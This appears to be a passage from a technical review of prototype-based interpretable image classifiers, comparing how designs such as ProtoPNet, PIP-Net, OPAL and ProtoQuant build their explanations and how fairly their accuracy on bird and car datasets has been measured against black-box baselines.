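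In ProtoPool, all classes share one pool of prototypes, and the network learns during training which ones each class uses. This assignment is differentiable, so it can be adjusted in small steps along with the backbone, and no pruning is needed afterwards. The experimenter must fix the size of the pool in advance. Nauta and colleagues list 202 prototypes for the 200 bird species and 195 for the 196 car models. With so few, the classes can't each have several prototypes of their own, so the network has to recognise most classes by their combination of shared parts.

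Nauta and colleagues found that, among the networks that came before PIP-Net, those with smaller explanations tended to mix more body parts within a single prototype. Elhadri and colleagues also describe a disadvantage of small pools in their survey. People find a few prototypes easier to read, but a larger number lets the network learn more meaningful ones. They report that nobody yet knows how to find the best number.

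### ProtoTree's yes-or-no tests

ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. At each branching point, the network tests whether one prototype is present in the photograph and follows the corresponding branch. The end of the path gives the predicted species.

On CUB, a ProtoTree with 202 prototypes uses an average of 8.3 of them per prediction, which shortens the explanation considerably. Each prototype is one test in a binary tree, so the tree has 203 end points, barely more than the number of species. If every test split the remaining end points in half, the average path would have about 7.7 tests, so 8.3 is close to the minimum.

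However, a short path is not always easy to follow. Some steps record that a part is absent, a kind of negative reasoning that Chen and colleagues wanted to keep out of ProtoPNet. A mistake also matters more in a tree, because a wrong turn excludes every species on the other branch, whereas in a sum of scores, strong matches can make up for a weak one. The steps are also hard to understand if people can't see the similarity being measured. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a path on which a bird scored between 0.960 and 0.993 against prototypes that people may not find similar to it at all.

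### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

Nauta and colleagues attribute the semantic gap to an assumption common in earlier networks, that images of one class share the same prototypes. Their example is clip art of children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. A network can predict the class without distinguishing suns from dogs, so it may learn one prototype for both, especially when training favours a small number of prototypes. PIP-Net therefore learns its prototypes first, without labels.

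A prototype in PIP-Net is one channel of the backbone's output. The ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone has 768 channels and ResNet-50 has 2,048, which sets an upper limit on the number of prototypes. The backbone's grid is also finer than ProtoPNet's, at 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 cells. Pretraining then works like this:

1. The program makes two altered versions of a photograph, using changes after which a person would still call them similar.
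2. At each position, the backbone produces one number per prototype. A *softmax* turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1, so the prototypes compete for the patch.
3. The program takes the shares for the same patch in both versions, multiplies them prototype by prototype and adds up the products.
4. The *alignment loss* is the negative logarithm of this sum, averaged over all positions. It is zero only if both versions assign the patch entirely to the same prototype.

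With two prototypes, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in both versions give a sum of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.69, even though the versions agree perfectly. The loss is therefore lowest when assignments are both clear and consistent.

The network could satisfy the first loss term trivially by assigning every patch of every photograph to one prototype. A second term prevents this. For each prototype, it adds up the highest share in each photograph of a training batch and applies the tanh function, which rises steeply from 0 and then levels off near 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the result, averaged over prototypes. A total of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, while a total of 2 gives only 0.04. Every prototype therefore has to appear somewhere in the batch, but a rare one need not appear as often as a common one such as sky.

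This pretraining takes ten epochs. The network then trains for another 60 with the species labels, keeping both losses. But the alignment loss only compares two versions of the same patch, so it never directly trains the network to group the wings of two different birds. That grouping has to come from the backbone's existing features, the limited number of prototypes, and later the labels.

PIP-Net gives each prototype a presence score between 0 and 1, which is its highest share at any position in the photograph. The class score is the sum of these scores multiplied by weights that cannot be negative, so a prototype can only add evidence. During training, the network replaces each class score s with log(s² + 1) before calculating probabilities. With the logarithm, raising a large weight helps training less than lowering an irrelevant one, and most weights fall to zero. On CUB, the ConvNeXt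 version keeps 495 prototypes, and 99.3% of its weights are zero. About 1,100 of the 153,600 weights remain above zero, or five or six per species. On average, ten prototypes contribute to the scores of all classes combined, and four contribute to the score of the predicted class.

If no relevant prototype is present, all class scores stay near zero, and the network can abstain. Nauta and colleagues tested this with thresholds set to accept 95% of images from the categories each network was trained on. A network trained on cats and dogs wrongly accepted 0.9% of car photographs and 12.9% of bird photographs. One trained on birds accepted 1.1% of car photographs and 8.1% of cat and dog photographs. This is a useful safeguard against unrelated objects, though a bird of an unknown species would be a harder test. PIP-Net also can't count how many times a prototype appears, because a presence score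 is the same for one spot on a wing as for five.

### ProtoSolo's single match

*ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) shortens the explanation further, to one row per species. Its network has ten prototypes per class, but only the best-matching one counts towards the class score. In the paper's example, a Laysan albatross scores 4.99 against a prototype of its own species, which becomes 15.89 points after weighting. Its best match among the western gull prototypes scores 1.92, which becomes 5.11 points.

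ProtoPNet compares each prototype with the values of all channels at one position in the feature map. ProtoSolo compares one channel's values at a time across all 49 positions, so each prototype is a 7 by 7 map of where a channel responds strongly. Peng and colleagues chose this design because a whole map contains more context than a single position, and it made their network more accurate than a version that compared latent patches.

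ProtoSolo searches all 64 channels for the map closest to the prototype and does not record which channel the prototype came from. A high score means only that some channel responds in the same places, and that channel could detect something else. The network also compares maps cell by cell, without sliding one over the other, so a bird facing left may not match a stored bird facing right. The explanation is short, but "this looks like that" refers more to the layout of a response than to the appearance of a part. On CUB, ProtoSolo is about four points less accurate than ProtoPNet.

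### OPAL's fixed directions

OPAL, published by Carretero and colleagues in August 2026, fixes the prototypes before training starts and trains only the backbone and one added layer. In most earlier networks, the prototypes and the backbone change together, so each has to adapt to changes in the other.

With five prototypes per class, CUB needs 1,000. The added layer produces one channel for each. A softmax makes the channels compete at every position, as in PIP-Net, and the network keeps each channel's highest value. It then rescales the resulting list of 1,000 numbers to length 1. Call this list z. Every class has a fixed *anchor*, a list with 1/√5 in the class's own five places and zeros everywhere else. The network chooses the class whose anchor is closest to z, which is the class with the highest value of

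z · a = (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅) / √5,

where z₁ to z₅ are the values in that class's five places. The best possible result is 1, when the five channels respond equally and all others are silent. If a single channel carries all the evidence, the result is only 0.45. The anchor therefore encourages the network to spread its evidence over five channels.

The softmax encourages those channels to respond in different places. Carretero and colleagues measured how often the five channels of a class peaked at the same position. Their results for CUB correspond to about 1.9 different positions per photograph without the softmax and 4.9 with it. This is a large improvement for a network with no loss term against repetition, although different positions can still be neighbouring cells on the same wing. OPAL trains in one stage with cross-entropy alone, whereas ProtoPNet needs three stages and several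 loss weights.

The simplification has drawbacks. OPAL cannot share prototypes between classes, so two species with the same wing need separate channels for it. With ten prototypes per class, some channels began to respond to background. OPAL also rescales z. Nauta and colleagues rejected this kind of rescaling for PIP-Net because it can turn a set of near-zero scores into large ones, which makes it harder for the model to abstain, and because it makes each prototype's score depend on all the others.

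### When a prototype is no longer a training patch

In ProtoPNet, "this looks like that" describes a calculation that anyone with the code could repeat by running both photographs through the backbone.

In OPAL, a prototype for CUB is a list of 999 zeros and a single 1. Carretero and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only possible form. Two lists without negative numbers whose dot product is zero cannot both be non-zero in the same place, so a thousand such lists, each a thousand numbers long, must each have one non-zero number in a different place. Which prototype uses which place makes no difference, because the added layer can learn any numbering of the channels.

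The prototype thus contains no information about birds. Everything that distinguishes a wing from a beak is in the backbone and the added layer. The patches that OPAL displays as examples are places where the same channel peaked in other photographs, and the network does not use them to classify a new photograph. The same is true of PIP-Net's patches. The explanation amounts to "this patch activates the same channel as those patches", which would also fit a channel in an ordinary network.

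These networks still calculate the class from the prototype scores alone in a simple final step, and each score comes from one position on the grid. However, they no longer have a fixed example against which someone could check the score.

That may be a small loss for a reader who mainly wants to know what a prototype stands for, because a single stored patch never showed which of its features mattered. Several patches narrow this down, although Elhadri and colleagues point out that the reader still has to guess what the patches have in common.

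Peng and colleagues also leave out projection, but they argue that the prototypes still closely match real images. They trained ProtoSolo and ProtoPNet without it and measured how far each prototype was from its nearest match in the training photographs. For ProtoSolo on CUB, the distance was 0.01, so the displayed picture represents the prototype almost exactly. For ProtoPNet it was 1.36, which they also consider close. But under ProtoPNet's formula, that distance gives a similarity score of about 0.4, well below the 1.447 that Chen and colleagues' sparrow scored against the wrong species. The two scores come from separately trained networks whose scales may differ, but a distance of 1.36 is still poor support for dropping projection from ProtoPNet.

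### Explanation size compared

Published counts of the prototypes in an explanation are not always comparable. Peng and colleagues conclude that earlier networks need at least eight prototypes to explain one class, but the 12 their table lists for PIP-Net is the total for all classes. Nauta and colleagues report five for the predicted class alone with the same backbone, and four with ConvNeXt.

The table below gives the sizes for CUB. The third column gives the total number of prototypes, across all classes, whose scores can affect a prediction. The number for the predicted class is in brackets where it is known. The ST-ProtoPNet figure uses Peng and colleagues' count of ten prototypes per class.

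| Network | Prototypes | Comparisons that count per prediction | Tied to a real patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 2,000 (10) | Yes |
| TesNet | 2,000 | 2,000 (10) | Yes |
| Deformable ProtoPNet, 2 by 2 | 2,000, with four parts each | 2,000 (10) | Yes, to interpolated patches from one photograph |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 2,000 (10) | Yes |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 400 | Yes |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 202 | Yes |
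| ProtoTree | 202 | 8.3 on average, along one path | Yes |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 495 | 10 (4) | No, each is a channel |
| ProtoSolo | 2,000 | 200 (1) | No, but the nearest training map is very close |
| OPAL | 1,000 | 1,000 (5) | No, each is a fixed direction |

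## Measuring the accuracy given up

Researchers have presented many newer designs as more accurate than ProtoPNet, and some as more accurate than ordinary networks. The second claim, if true in general, would mean that prototypes don't reduce accuracy, but much of the evidence for it comes from comparing networks that differ in more than the use of prototypes.

### What a fair comparison needs

A researcher who wants to isolate the effect of prototypes has to keep everything else the same:

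- The two networks share a backbone and its pretraining. A backbone that has already learned from wildlife photographs has a head start on birds.
- They classify the same images, at the same resolution and either cropped or full. On CUB, cropping is worth about five points to ProtoPNet, a bigger difference than most new designs make.
- They train on the same augmented photographs (the rotated, skewed and mirrored copies).
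- They get the same amount of tuning. A network that had a hundred trials with different settings will often beat an equally good one that had a single trial.
- The researcher chooses the final version of each on validation photographs and keeps the test photographs for the last measurement. Otherwise the winner is partly the version that happened to suit the test set.

Small differences in accuracy can be luck, because two networks with the same accuracy get different photographs wrong. If exactly one of the two is right on 900 of CUB's 5,794 test photographs, the gap between them has a standard error of about √900, or 30 photographs, which is 0.5 percentage points. A lead of less than one point on CUB is therefore weak evidence of a real difference unless it recurs with other backbones.

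### ProtoPNet's own results

Chen and colleagues compared the accuracy of ProtoPNet with that of its black-box baseline on six backbones, using cropped CUB images. The last column of the table gives each difference as a number of test photographs.

| Backbone | Baseline | ProtoPNet | Difference in points | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 | 87 fewer |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 | 168 fewer |
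| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 | 180 more |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 | 203 more |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 | 17 more |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 | 122 more |

With ResNet-34, the baseline misclassified about 1,025 photographs and ProtoPNet about 1,205. That is 18% more mistakes, and far too many to be luck.

The comparison meets most of the conditions. Both kinds of network started from ImageNet weights and trained on the same augmented, cropped photographs, and each accuracy is the mean of three runs, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.4 points. The comparison is weakest on tuning, because Chen and colleagues chose the length of ProtoPNet's latent patches by cross-validation but report no matching search for the baselines in the main text. ResNet-152 also did slightly worse than the much shallower ResNet-34, so the baselines may have had room to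 improve, and better baselines would make the measured loss of accuracy larger.

ProtoPNet gained accuracy only with the two VGG backbones, which have the weakest baselines, and lost accuracy with the other four. The average loss over all six is 0.8 points, but this understates the loss for someone who can choose the backbone. The best baseline network reaches 82.3% and the best ProtoPNet reaches 80.2%, a loss of 2.1 points.

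Chen and colleagues report a difference of at most 3 points on Stanford Cars. The losses were larger on Stanford Dogs, a set of 120 breeds. In Donnelly and colleagues' results, ProtoPNet was 3.7 points below the baseline with VGG-19, 6.8 below with DenseNet-161 and 9.0 below with ResNet-152. So the losses are not as small on every fine-grained task as they are on birds and cars.

### Adding networks together

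Chen and colleagues recovered some accuracy by adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets, with VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 backbones. On cropped CUB images, single ProtoPNets with these backbones average 78.0%, 79.2% and 80.2% accuracy, while the combined model reached 84.8%.

Summing the three networks' outputs helps because different backbones make partly different mistakes. If one network scores the wrong sparrow species slightly above the right one, the other two can outweigh it. If the mistakes were fully independent, at least two of the three networks would be right on about 89% of photographs. Summing is not quite the same as a majority vote, but its accuracy is below 89%, which suggests that several networks misclassify some of the same photographs.

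The combined network still outputs a weighted sum of similarity scores, and Chen and colleagues argue that it keeps the same interpretable form. But each species now has 30 prototypes, so a reader who wants to know why the network chose one sparrow species over another has to compare 60 scores instead of 20. The scores are also harder to compare because each backbone has its own latent space, so a score of 4 could be a close match in one network and an ordinary match in another.

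The 84.8% doesn't measure the accuracy cost either, because Chen and colleagues compared three combined ProtoPNets with single black-box networks, such as B-CNN, which reached 85.1% on cropped images. Combining three black-box baselines would probably improve their accuracy too, and a single ResNet-34 baseline is within 2.5 points of the three ProtoPNets. On Stanford Cars, three combined ProtoPNets reached 91.4%, level with B-CNN at 91.3% and 1.4 points below the best model in the comparison.

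Combining models also improved the accuracy of later designs, but by very different amounts. In the comparison by Donnelly and colleagues on full CUB images, accuracy rose from 82.2% with one ProtoTree to 87.2% with five, and from 86.4% with one Deformable ProtoPNet to 87.8% with five. Using five Deformable ProtoPNets adds 1.4 points but increases the explanation for one species from 40 pairs of boxes to 200.

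### Tuning the original design

By 2024, the published accuracies of several prototype networks were well above ProtoPNet's. Willard and colleagues wanted to know whether better designs or better tuning explained the improvement. They built ProtoPNeXt, a software framework with interchangeable backbones, prototype layers and final layers, and used it to tune three kinds of network under the same computing budget: the original ProtoPNet with its squared distance, the same network with cosine similarity, and a network with both cosine similarity and deformable prototypes.

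The search covered the number of prototypes per species (1 to 16), the number of added layers, the learning rates and the weights of the loss terms, among other settings. It used Bayesian optimisation, in which a fast statistical model uses earlier trials to predict which settings to try next. Each search lasted three days on four graphics cards, with one network training on each card at a time. The networks learned from 90% of CUB's training photographs, uncropped, and the remaining 10% served as the validation set.

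Cosine similarity gave higher accuracy than distance with all six backbones. Even the cosine networks trained with the search's first settings were more accurate than the best distance-based network the search found, so in this experiment the change of similarity measure mattered more than the tuning. TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet also replaced ProtoPNet's distance when they introduced their better-known features, and much of their improvement probably came from the new similarity measure.

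The table below compares the tuned networks' results with the figures that Donnelly and colleagues published for full CUB images. The tuned networks are the second kind, with ordinary prototypes and cosine similarity. One table in Willard and colleagues' paper has its DenseNet and VGG columns swapped, so the numbers here follow the paper's other tables, which agree with those of Donnelly and colleagues.

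| Backbone | Black-box baseline | ProtoPNet, retrained | Deformable ProtoPNet, 2 by 2 | Tuned, chosen on validation set | Tuned, chosen on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.9% | 70.3% | 75.7% | 74.2% | 74.7% |
| VGG-19 | 71.3% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 74.1% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.7% | 81.1% | 86.4% | 86.4% | 87.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.2% | 74.0% | 79.0% | 75.5% | 77.6% |
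| DenseNet-161 | 80.0% | 75.4% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 80.9% |

Cosine similarity and tuning together raised the original design by 1.5 to 5.3 points. With ResNet-50, the result equals Deformable ProtoPNet's 86.4%, without any movable parts. (A second search, which also rewarded prototype quality, gave up only 0.2 points of this.)

With the other five backbones, Deformable ProtoPNet is still 0.5 to 3.5 points ahead. Letting the parts move probably does not explain this lead, because Donnelly and colleagues' networks scored within 0.4 points of these figures when their parts could not move. Their networks did have a finer grid, of 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7, and were trained with a loss that encourages a wider margin between classes. Willard and colleagues also set aside a tenth of the training photographs for validation, which earlier work generally did not do.

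The last two columns show how much a researcher can gain by using the test set to choose the final network. The difference is 0.6 points with ResNet-50 and as much as 2.1 with DenseNet-121. Willard and colleagues report both numbers because many earlier papers had no separate validation set, which makes the higher number the fairer comparison with those papers. But many claimed improvements of one prototype network over another are no larger than this difference.

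Their claim to the best accuracy on two of the six backbones is an example. For DenseNet-161, they compare 80.9%, chosen on the test set, with 80.8% for Deformable ProtoPNet. But the 80.8% is for the version with fixed parts, and the version with movable parts had reached 81.2%. ResNet-50 is therefore the only backbone with a new best result, and only when that result is chosen on the test set.

Tuning is a plausible alternative explanation for the progress since 2019, but the experiment doesn't show that it accounts for all of it. There is stronger evidence that cosine similarity works better than ProtoPNet's distance.

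### The ResNet-50 baseline

On ResNet-50, a tuned prototype network scores 7.7 points above the black-box baseline, but most of that gap probably comes from pretraining.

In both papers, the prototype networks' ResNet-50 was pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs labelled by species, so it had already learned to tell species apart before training on CUB. The other five backbones were pretrained on ImageNet, whose categories cover many kinds of objects.

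Donnelly and colleagues don't say whether their ResNet-50 baseline, which scored 78.7%, was also pretrained on iNaturalist, but their results suggest that it was not. Its score falls between the baselines for ResNet-34 (76.0%) and ResNet-152 (79.2%), as expected for a network of intermediate depth with ordinary ImageNet weights. Deformable ProtoPNet scored 86.4% with ResNet-50, far above its 76.8% with ResNet-34 and 79.6% with ResNet-152. If the ResNet-50 baseline had also started from iNaturalist, it should have shown a similar jump.

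Jia and colleagues used iNaturalist pretraining for every ResNet-50 they trained on CUB, with or without prototypes. Their ResNet-50 baseline reached 85.1% on cropped images, 5.1 points above their ResNet-34 baseline. With the same pretraining, the original ProtoPNet reached 84.0%, 1.1 points below the ResNet-50 baseline.

The dog experiments by Willard and colleagues point to the same conclusion. Their tuned ResNet-50 was the best backbone for birds by almost six points, but its accuracy on Stanford Dogs was only 66.8%, compared with 85.4% for DenseNet-161 and 78.8% for VGG-19. Its advantage on birds is therefore probably due to its pretraining data.

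Excluding ResNet-50, the tuned networks in the table range from 2.7 points below their baselines to 3.3 above, averaging 0.5 above. This comparison may still favor the prototype networks, because they went through a three-day search and the baselines, which Willard and colleagues took from the earlier paper, did not.

### Later networks against their own baselines

Two papers from 2026 report prototype networks that clearly beat their baselines. Adaptive Manifold Prototypes (AMP), by Jia and colleagues, keeps the prototypes of a class exactly perpendicular throughout training, whereas TesNet only encourages this with a loss term. AMP also learns how many of its ten prototypes each class needs, and most CUB images activate three. The other network, OPAL, by Carretero and colleagues, uses fixed directions as prototypes.

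In the table, the number in brackets is the difference from the black-box baseline that the same researchers trained or reported. "iNaturalist" applies only to CUB, and the networks for cars always started from ImageNet weights.

| Network | Backbone | Images | Pretraining | CUB | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, in Jia and colleagues' comparison | ResNet-34 | Both cropped, 448 pixels | ImageNet | 80.5% (+0.5) | 88.0% (+1.3) |
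| ProtoPNet, in the same comparison | ResNet-50 | Both cropped, 448 pixels | iNaturalist | 84.0% (−1.1) | 88.7% (+0.7) |
| TesNet, in the same comparison | ResNet-50 | Both cropped, 448 pixels | iNaturalist | 86.2% (+1.1) | 89.6% (+1.6) |
| AMP | ResNet-34 | Both cropped, 448 pixels | ImageNet | 85.5% (+5.5) | 91.3% (+4.6) |
| AMP | ResNet-50 | Both cropped, 448 pixels | iNaturalist | 88.4% (+3.3) | 92.0% (+4.0) |
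| OPAL | ResNet-50 | CUB cropped, Cars full, 224 pixels | ImageNet | 80.8% (+8.2) | 84.3% (+12.4) |
| OPAL | ResNet-152 | CUB cropped, Cars full, 224 pixels | ImageNet | 80.7% (+4.7) | 85.1% (+11.4) |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CUB cropped, Cars full, 224 pixels | ImageNet | 85.6% (+1.4) | 90.3% (+2.5) |
| OPAL | ConvNeXt-Base | CUB cropped, Cars full, 224 pixels | ImageNet | 86.3% (+4.2) | 91.4% (+9.3) |

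AMP beat the baseline by 3.3 to 7.7 points across both datasets and all four backbones that Jia and colleagues tried. Requiring the prototypes to be perpendicular seems to account for most of this lead, because without that constraint the ResNet-50 version's accuracy on CUB fell to 85.2%, almost exactly the baseline's.

The baselines are less convincing. Jia and colleagues describe AMP's training in detail but not the baselines' training. Their ResNet-34 baseline reached 80.0% on cropped CUB images, 2.3 points below Chen and colleagues' 2019 baseline, even though its images had four times as many pixels. This lower baseline is also why the same ProtoPNet design with the same backbone loses 3.1 points in the 2019 comparison but gains 0.5 in this one. With ResNet-34, AMP would still beat the older baseline by 3.2 points, though some of that lead could come from the larger images.

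Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL more broadly, with nine backbones on five datasets. It matched or beat the baseline in 39 of 45 comparisons, by 2.94 points on average, and never fell more than 1.0 point behind. As described, the set-up is one of the fairest in this literature. OPAL and the baseline had the same pretraining, images, augmentation and training schedule, and the researchers selected each final model on a validation set and averaged results over three runs.

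Yet the same schedule may not suit both networks equally well, and several of the baselines look undertrained. The ResNet-152 baseline reached 76.0% on cropped CUB images, while Chen and colleagues' had reached 81.5%. OPAL's 80.7% is 4.7 points above the newer baseline but 0.8 below the older one. The newer baseline is lower partly because Carretero and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training photographs for validation, but that doesn't explain why larger baselines did worse than smaller ones. On Stanford Cars, accuracy fell from 87.8% with ConvNeXt-Tiny to 83.9% with ConvNeXt-Small and 82.1% with ConvNeXt-Base. Choosing a learning rate separately for each network might have removed much of OPAL's advantage.

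The advantage is also largest where the baselines are weakest. OPAL gained an average of 4.5 points on CUB and 7.6 on Stanford Cars, but only 0.9 on the other three datasets, which cover pets, dogs and flowers. On ImageNet, which has a thousand general categories, it scored 0.6 points below the baseline.

Another experiment in the paper separates the effect of OPAL's prototypes from that of its unusual final layer. Carretero and colleagues kept the fixed class anchors but removed the competition between channels and averaged each channel over the whole image, so the network no longer tied its evidence to single patches. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, this version scored 85.0% on CUB and 90.6% on Stanford Cars, compared with 85.6% and 90.3% for full OPAL. Most of the gain over the ordinary baseline therefore came from the anchors, which a black-box network could also use. Compared with this stronger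 baseline, the part-by-part evidence made little difference to accuracy.

That is still a good result for prototypes. It is also better evidence than the headline average that they reduce accuracy only slightly, because only the part-based steps changed.

Carretero and colleagues also compare OPAL with eight earlier interpretable networks, but their table mixes backbones. It lists ProtoPNet's 2019 ResNet-34 result on CUB, 79.2%, as 5.0 points below a ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline, although ProtoPNet lost 3.1 points against its own baseline. The accuracy reported for a single design can also vary between papers. TesNet reaches 92.6% on Stanford Cars in this table and at most 90.0% in Jia and colleagues' comparison.

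### The gap to the strongest black-box networks

Specialised black-box networks for fine-grained recognition are considerably more accurate than ordinary baselines with the same backbones.

TASN is the most accurate black-box network that Donnelly and colleagues list for full CUB images, at 87.0%. A single Deformable ProtoPNet comes within 0.6 points of it, but only with iNaturalist pretraining. With ImageNet pretraining, the best single Deformable ProtoPNet reached 81.2%, 5.8 points below TASN.

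Jia and colleagues compared AMP with three specialised black-box networks on cropped images. The best of the three was PMG, which trains on images that have been cut into pieces and rearranged, and it beat AMP with every backbone on both datasets. The table shows each network's best result.

| Dataset, cropped | AMP | PMG | Gap in points | Extra mistakes by AMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, ResNet-50 with iNaturalist pretraining | 88.4% | 89.2% | 0.8 | 46 of 5,794 |
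| Stanford Cars, DenseNet-161 | 92.5% | 94.0% | 1.5 | 121 of 8,041 |

On birds, the gap ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 points across the four backbones. Any one of these differences could be chance, though all four favour PMG. On cars, the gap is 1.5 or 1.6 points with every backbone, which at this level of accuracy means a quarter more mistakes. Users would have to decide whether the explanations are worth the extra mistakes.

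PMG dates from 2020, so the gap to the best black-box model of 2026 is at least this large and possibly much larger. Newer backbones, including frozen ones, could raise the accuracy of both kinds of network.

Newer, more general models do not always score higher on these datasets. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* includes results for LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. After fine-tuning on questions with short answers, the better of two versions correctly named 86.3% of the birds and 91.7% of the cars. AMP's best results are 2.1 and 0.8 points higher, helped by cropped images and, for the birds, a backbone pretrained on wildlife photographs.

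## Using vision transformers and frozen foundation models

Most of the prototype networks described so far have convolutional backbones that were trained further on images of birds or cars. Newer ones often use a *vision transformer*, and some use a *foundation model* (a large network pretrained on broad data) without training it further.

A vision transformer cuts a photograph into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers, called a token. DINOv2, a foundation model that learned from unlabelled images, uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so a 224 by 224 photograph gives a grid of 16 by 16 tokens. Each layer then applies attention, which updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the others. An extra token, the CLS token, has no position in the image and summarises the whole of it. Black-box classifiers often use only this summary, but a prototype network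 needs the tokens that have positions, because these are its latent patches.

### What attention does to latent patches

In a convolutional network, information spreads between neighbouring positions, so a latent patch usually depends most on nearby pixels, even if its receptive field covers the whole image. Attention has no built-in preference for neighbours, so in a photograph of a bird, a patch on the wing can take in information about the beak in the first layer. By the last layer, that patch's representation may contain more information about the species than about the wing. Training on species labels encourages this, because a prototype that identifies the species from any patch, even a patch of sky, lowers the loss.

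Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, trained several older designs on DINOv2 with five prototypes per species. ProtoPNet classified 88.2% of CUB test images correctly but scored 1.3 out of 100 for consistency, which measures whether a prototype matches the same body part in different images. In the paper's two pictured examples, ProtoPNet's heatmaps lie mostly on the background. TesNet, on the same backbone, classified 90.4% of images correctly and scored 58.6 for consistency. Using a transformer therefore doesn't rule out prototypes that stay on one body part, but high accuracy doesn't show that a model has them.

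Two designs try to keep the prototypes on parts of the object. ProtoPFormer (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2022) compares global prototypes with the CLS token and local prototypes with the patches. The global view steers the local prototypes towards the foreground, and an extra loss term concentrates each one on a single part. In ProtoViT (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024), a prototype consists of several small parts that match different patches. These can form an irregular shape but have to stay near one another, and the network drops any that aren't needed. Both designs control where a prototype matches, but they can't remove the information from other patches that attention has already mixed into the matched patch.

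*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists accuracies for two prototype networks, ProtoViT and ProtoPFormer, beside those of an ordinary small vision transformer, DeiT-Small. On CUB, DeiT-Small reached 86.9%, ProtoViT 85.4% and ProtoPFormer 84.9%. On Stanford Cars, both prototype networks beat DeiT-Small, which reached 89.9%, compared with 91.8% for ProtoViT and 90.1% for ProtoPFormer. The networks probably differ in training as well as in prototypes, so gaps of a point or two are hard to interpret.

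### Prototypes on fixed features

Freezing the backbone saves computing time and preserves the information about parts learned in pretraining, which training on species labels could overwrite. The usual black-box baseline for a frozen backbone is a *linear probe*, a single layer of weights trained on the backbone's output.

Zhu and colleagues find their prototypes by clustering. For each species, they assign each latent patch that lies on the bird to one of five prototypes. The assignment maximizes total similarity while giving every prototype about the same number of patches. Each prototype then moves towards the average of its patches. Without these assignment rules, accuracy on CUB was only 9.3%.

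With DINOv2 frozen, the finished prototypes classified 78.0% of CUB images correctly. Zhu and colleagues then inserted one new transformer block into the backbone and trained only that block and the weights of the class scores, keeping the prototypes fixed, which raised accuracy to 91.0%. They report no black-box baseline, but Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, measured 90.4% for a linear probe on a DINOv2 of the same size. Compared with that probe, the prototypes were about 12 points less accurate without the new block and no less accurate with it.

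The new block has about 7 million weights and applies attention again, this time with training on species labels. It can therefore move information about the species into each patch before any comparison. The prototypes are also less concrete than ProtoPNet's. They are cluster averages that are never projected onto real training samples, as Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProtoSSL*, which applies prototypes to heart recordings and audio.

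### ProtoQuant's codebook

ProtoQuant replaces separate prototypes for each class with a *codebook*, a shared list of vectors that stands in for all the latent patches the backbone produces. Training works as follows:

1. The frozen backbone turns the training photographs into latent patches.
2. The program assigns each patch to the code with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Each code moves to reduce its squared distance from the patches assigned to it. This step uses no labels.
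4. A new last layer learns from the labels to score the classes, much as in PIP-Net.

Janusz and colleagues describe the codes as faithful representations of the training data. However, the loss in the third step is lowest when each code is the average of its patches, so a code is typically near many real patches without being one of them.

With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, ProtoQuant reached 87.6% accuracy on CUB, compared with 88.4% for the ordinary network. On Stanford Cars it was slightly ahead, at 92.6% against 92.4%. It also works on ImageNet, which few prototype networks have handled well. Its accuracy there was 3.0 points lower than the ordinary network's with ResNet-50, 1.3 points lower with ConvNeXt-Large and 0.6 points lower with the transformer ViT-B/16. The ViT-B/16 baseline averages the patches, and the loss grows to 0.9 points against a more accurate baseline that uses the CLS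 token. Janusz and colleagues chose the final version of each network using the same validation images on which they report accuracy, so the accuracies are probably a little high.

The codebook can be small. With 500 codes for 200 species, accuracy on CUB was 86.0%, and it hardly changed beyond 4,000 codes. But the network uses many codes for each species. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten codes with the highest weights for each species, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%, and even with 50 codes it was 85.1%. Training the ten-code network further, including its codes, raised accuracy to 86.1%, 2.3 points below the ordinary network. That gap is a fairer estimate of the accuracy lost when explanations are short enough for a person to read, although the further training also moved the codes away from the averages found in the first stage.

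Pardyl and colleagues explain that ProtoQuant's published procedure freezes the backbone only after training it to classify the target dataset. On birds, the codebook therefore describes features already trained to separate the 200 species. When Pardyl and colleagues instead ran ProtoQuant on a DINOv2 that had never been trained on the dataset, a linear classifier on its prototype scores reached 84.9% on CUB, 5.5 points below the linear probe.

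### DINO-QPM's fifty features

Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026), in *DINO-QPM*, aim for a much shorter explanation and do not compare patches with stored examples. A small four-layer network converts each DINOv2 patch separately into 512 features, and averaging over the patches gives one value per feature. An optimisation program then selects 50 features that are informative about the classes and unlike one another, and assigns five to each class. The small network trains again with this assignment fixed. A class score is the unweighted sum of the class's five features.

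Fifty features allow about 2.1 million different sets of five, easily enough for 200 species. Similar species can share most of their features. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features, and the fifth feature of Brewer's blackbird responds to the beak, which birdwatchers also use to tell the two apart.

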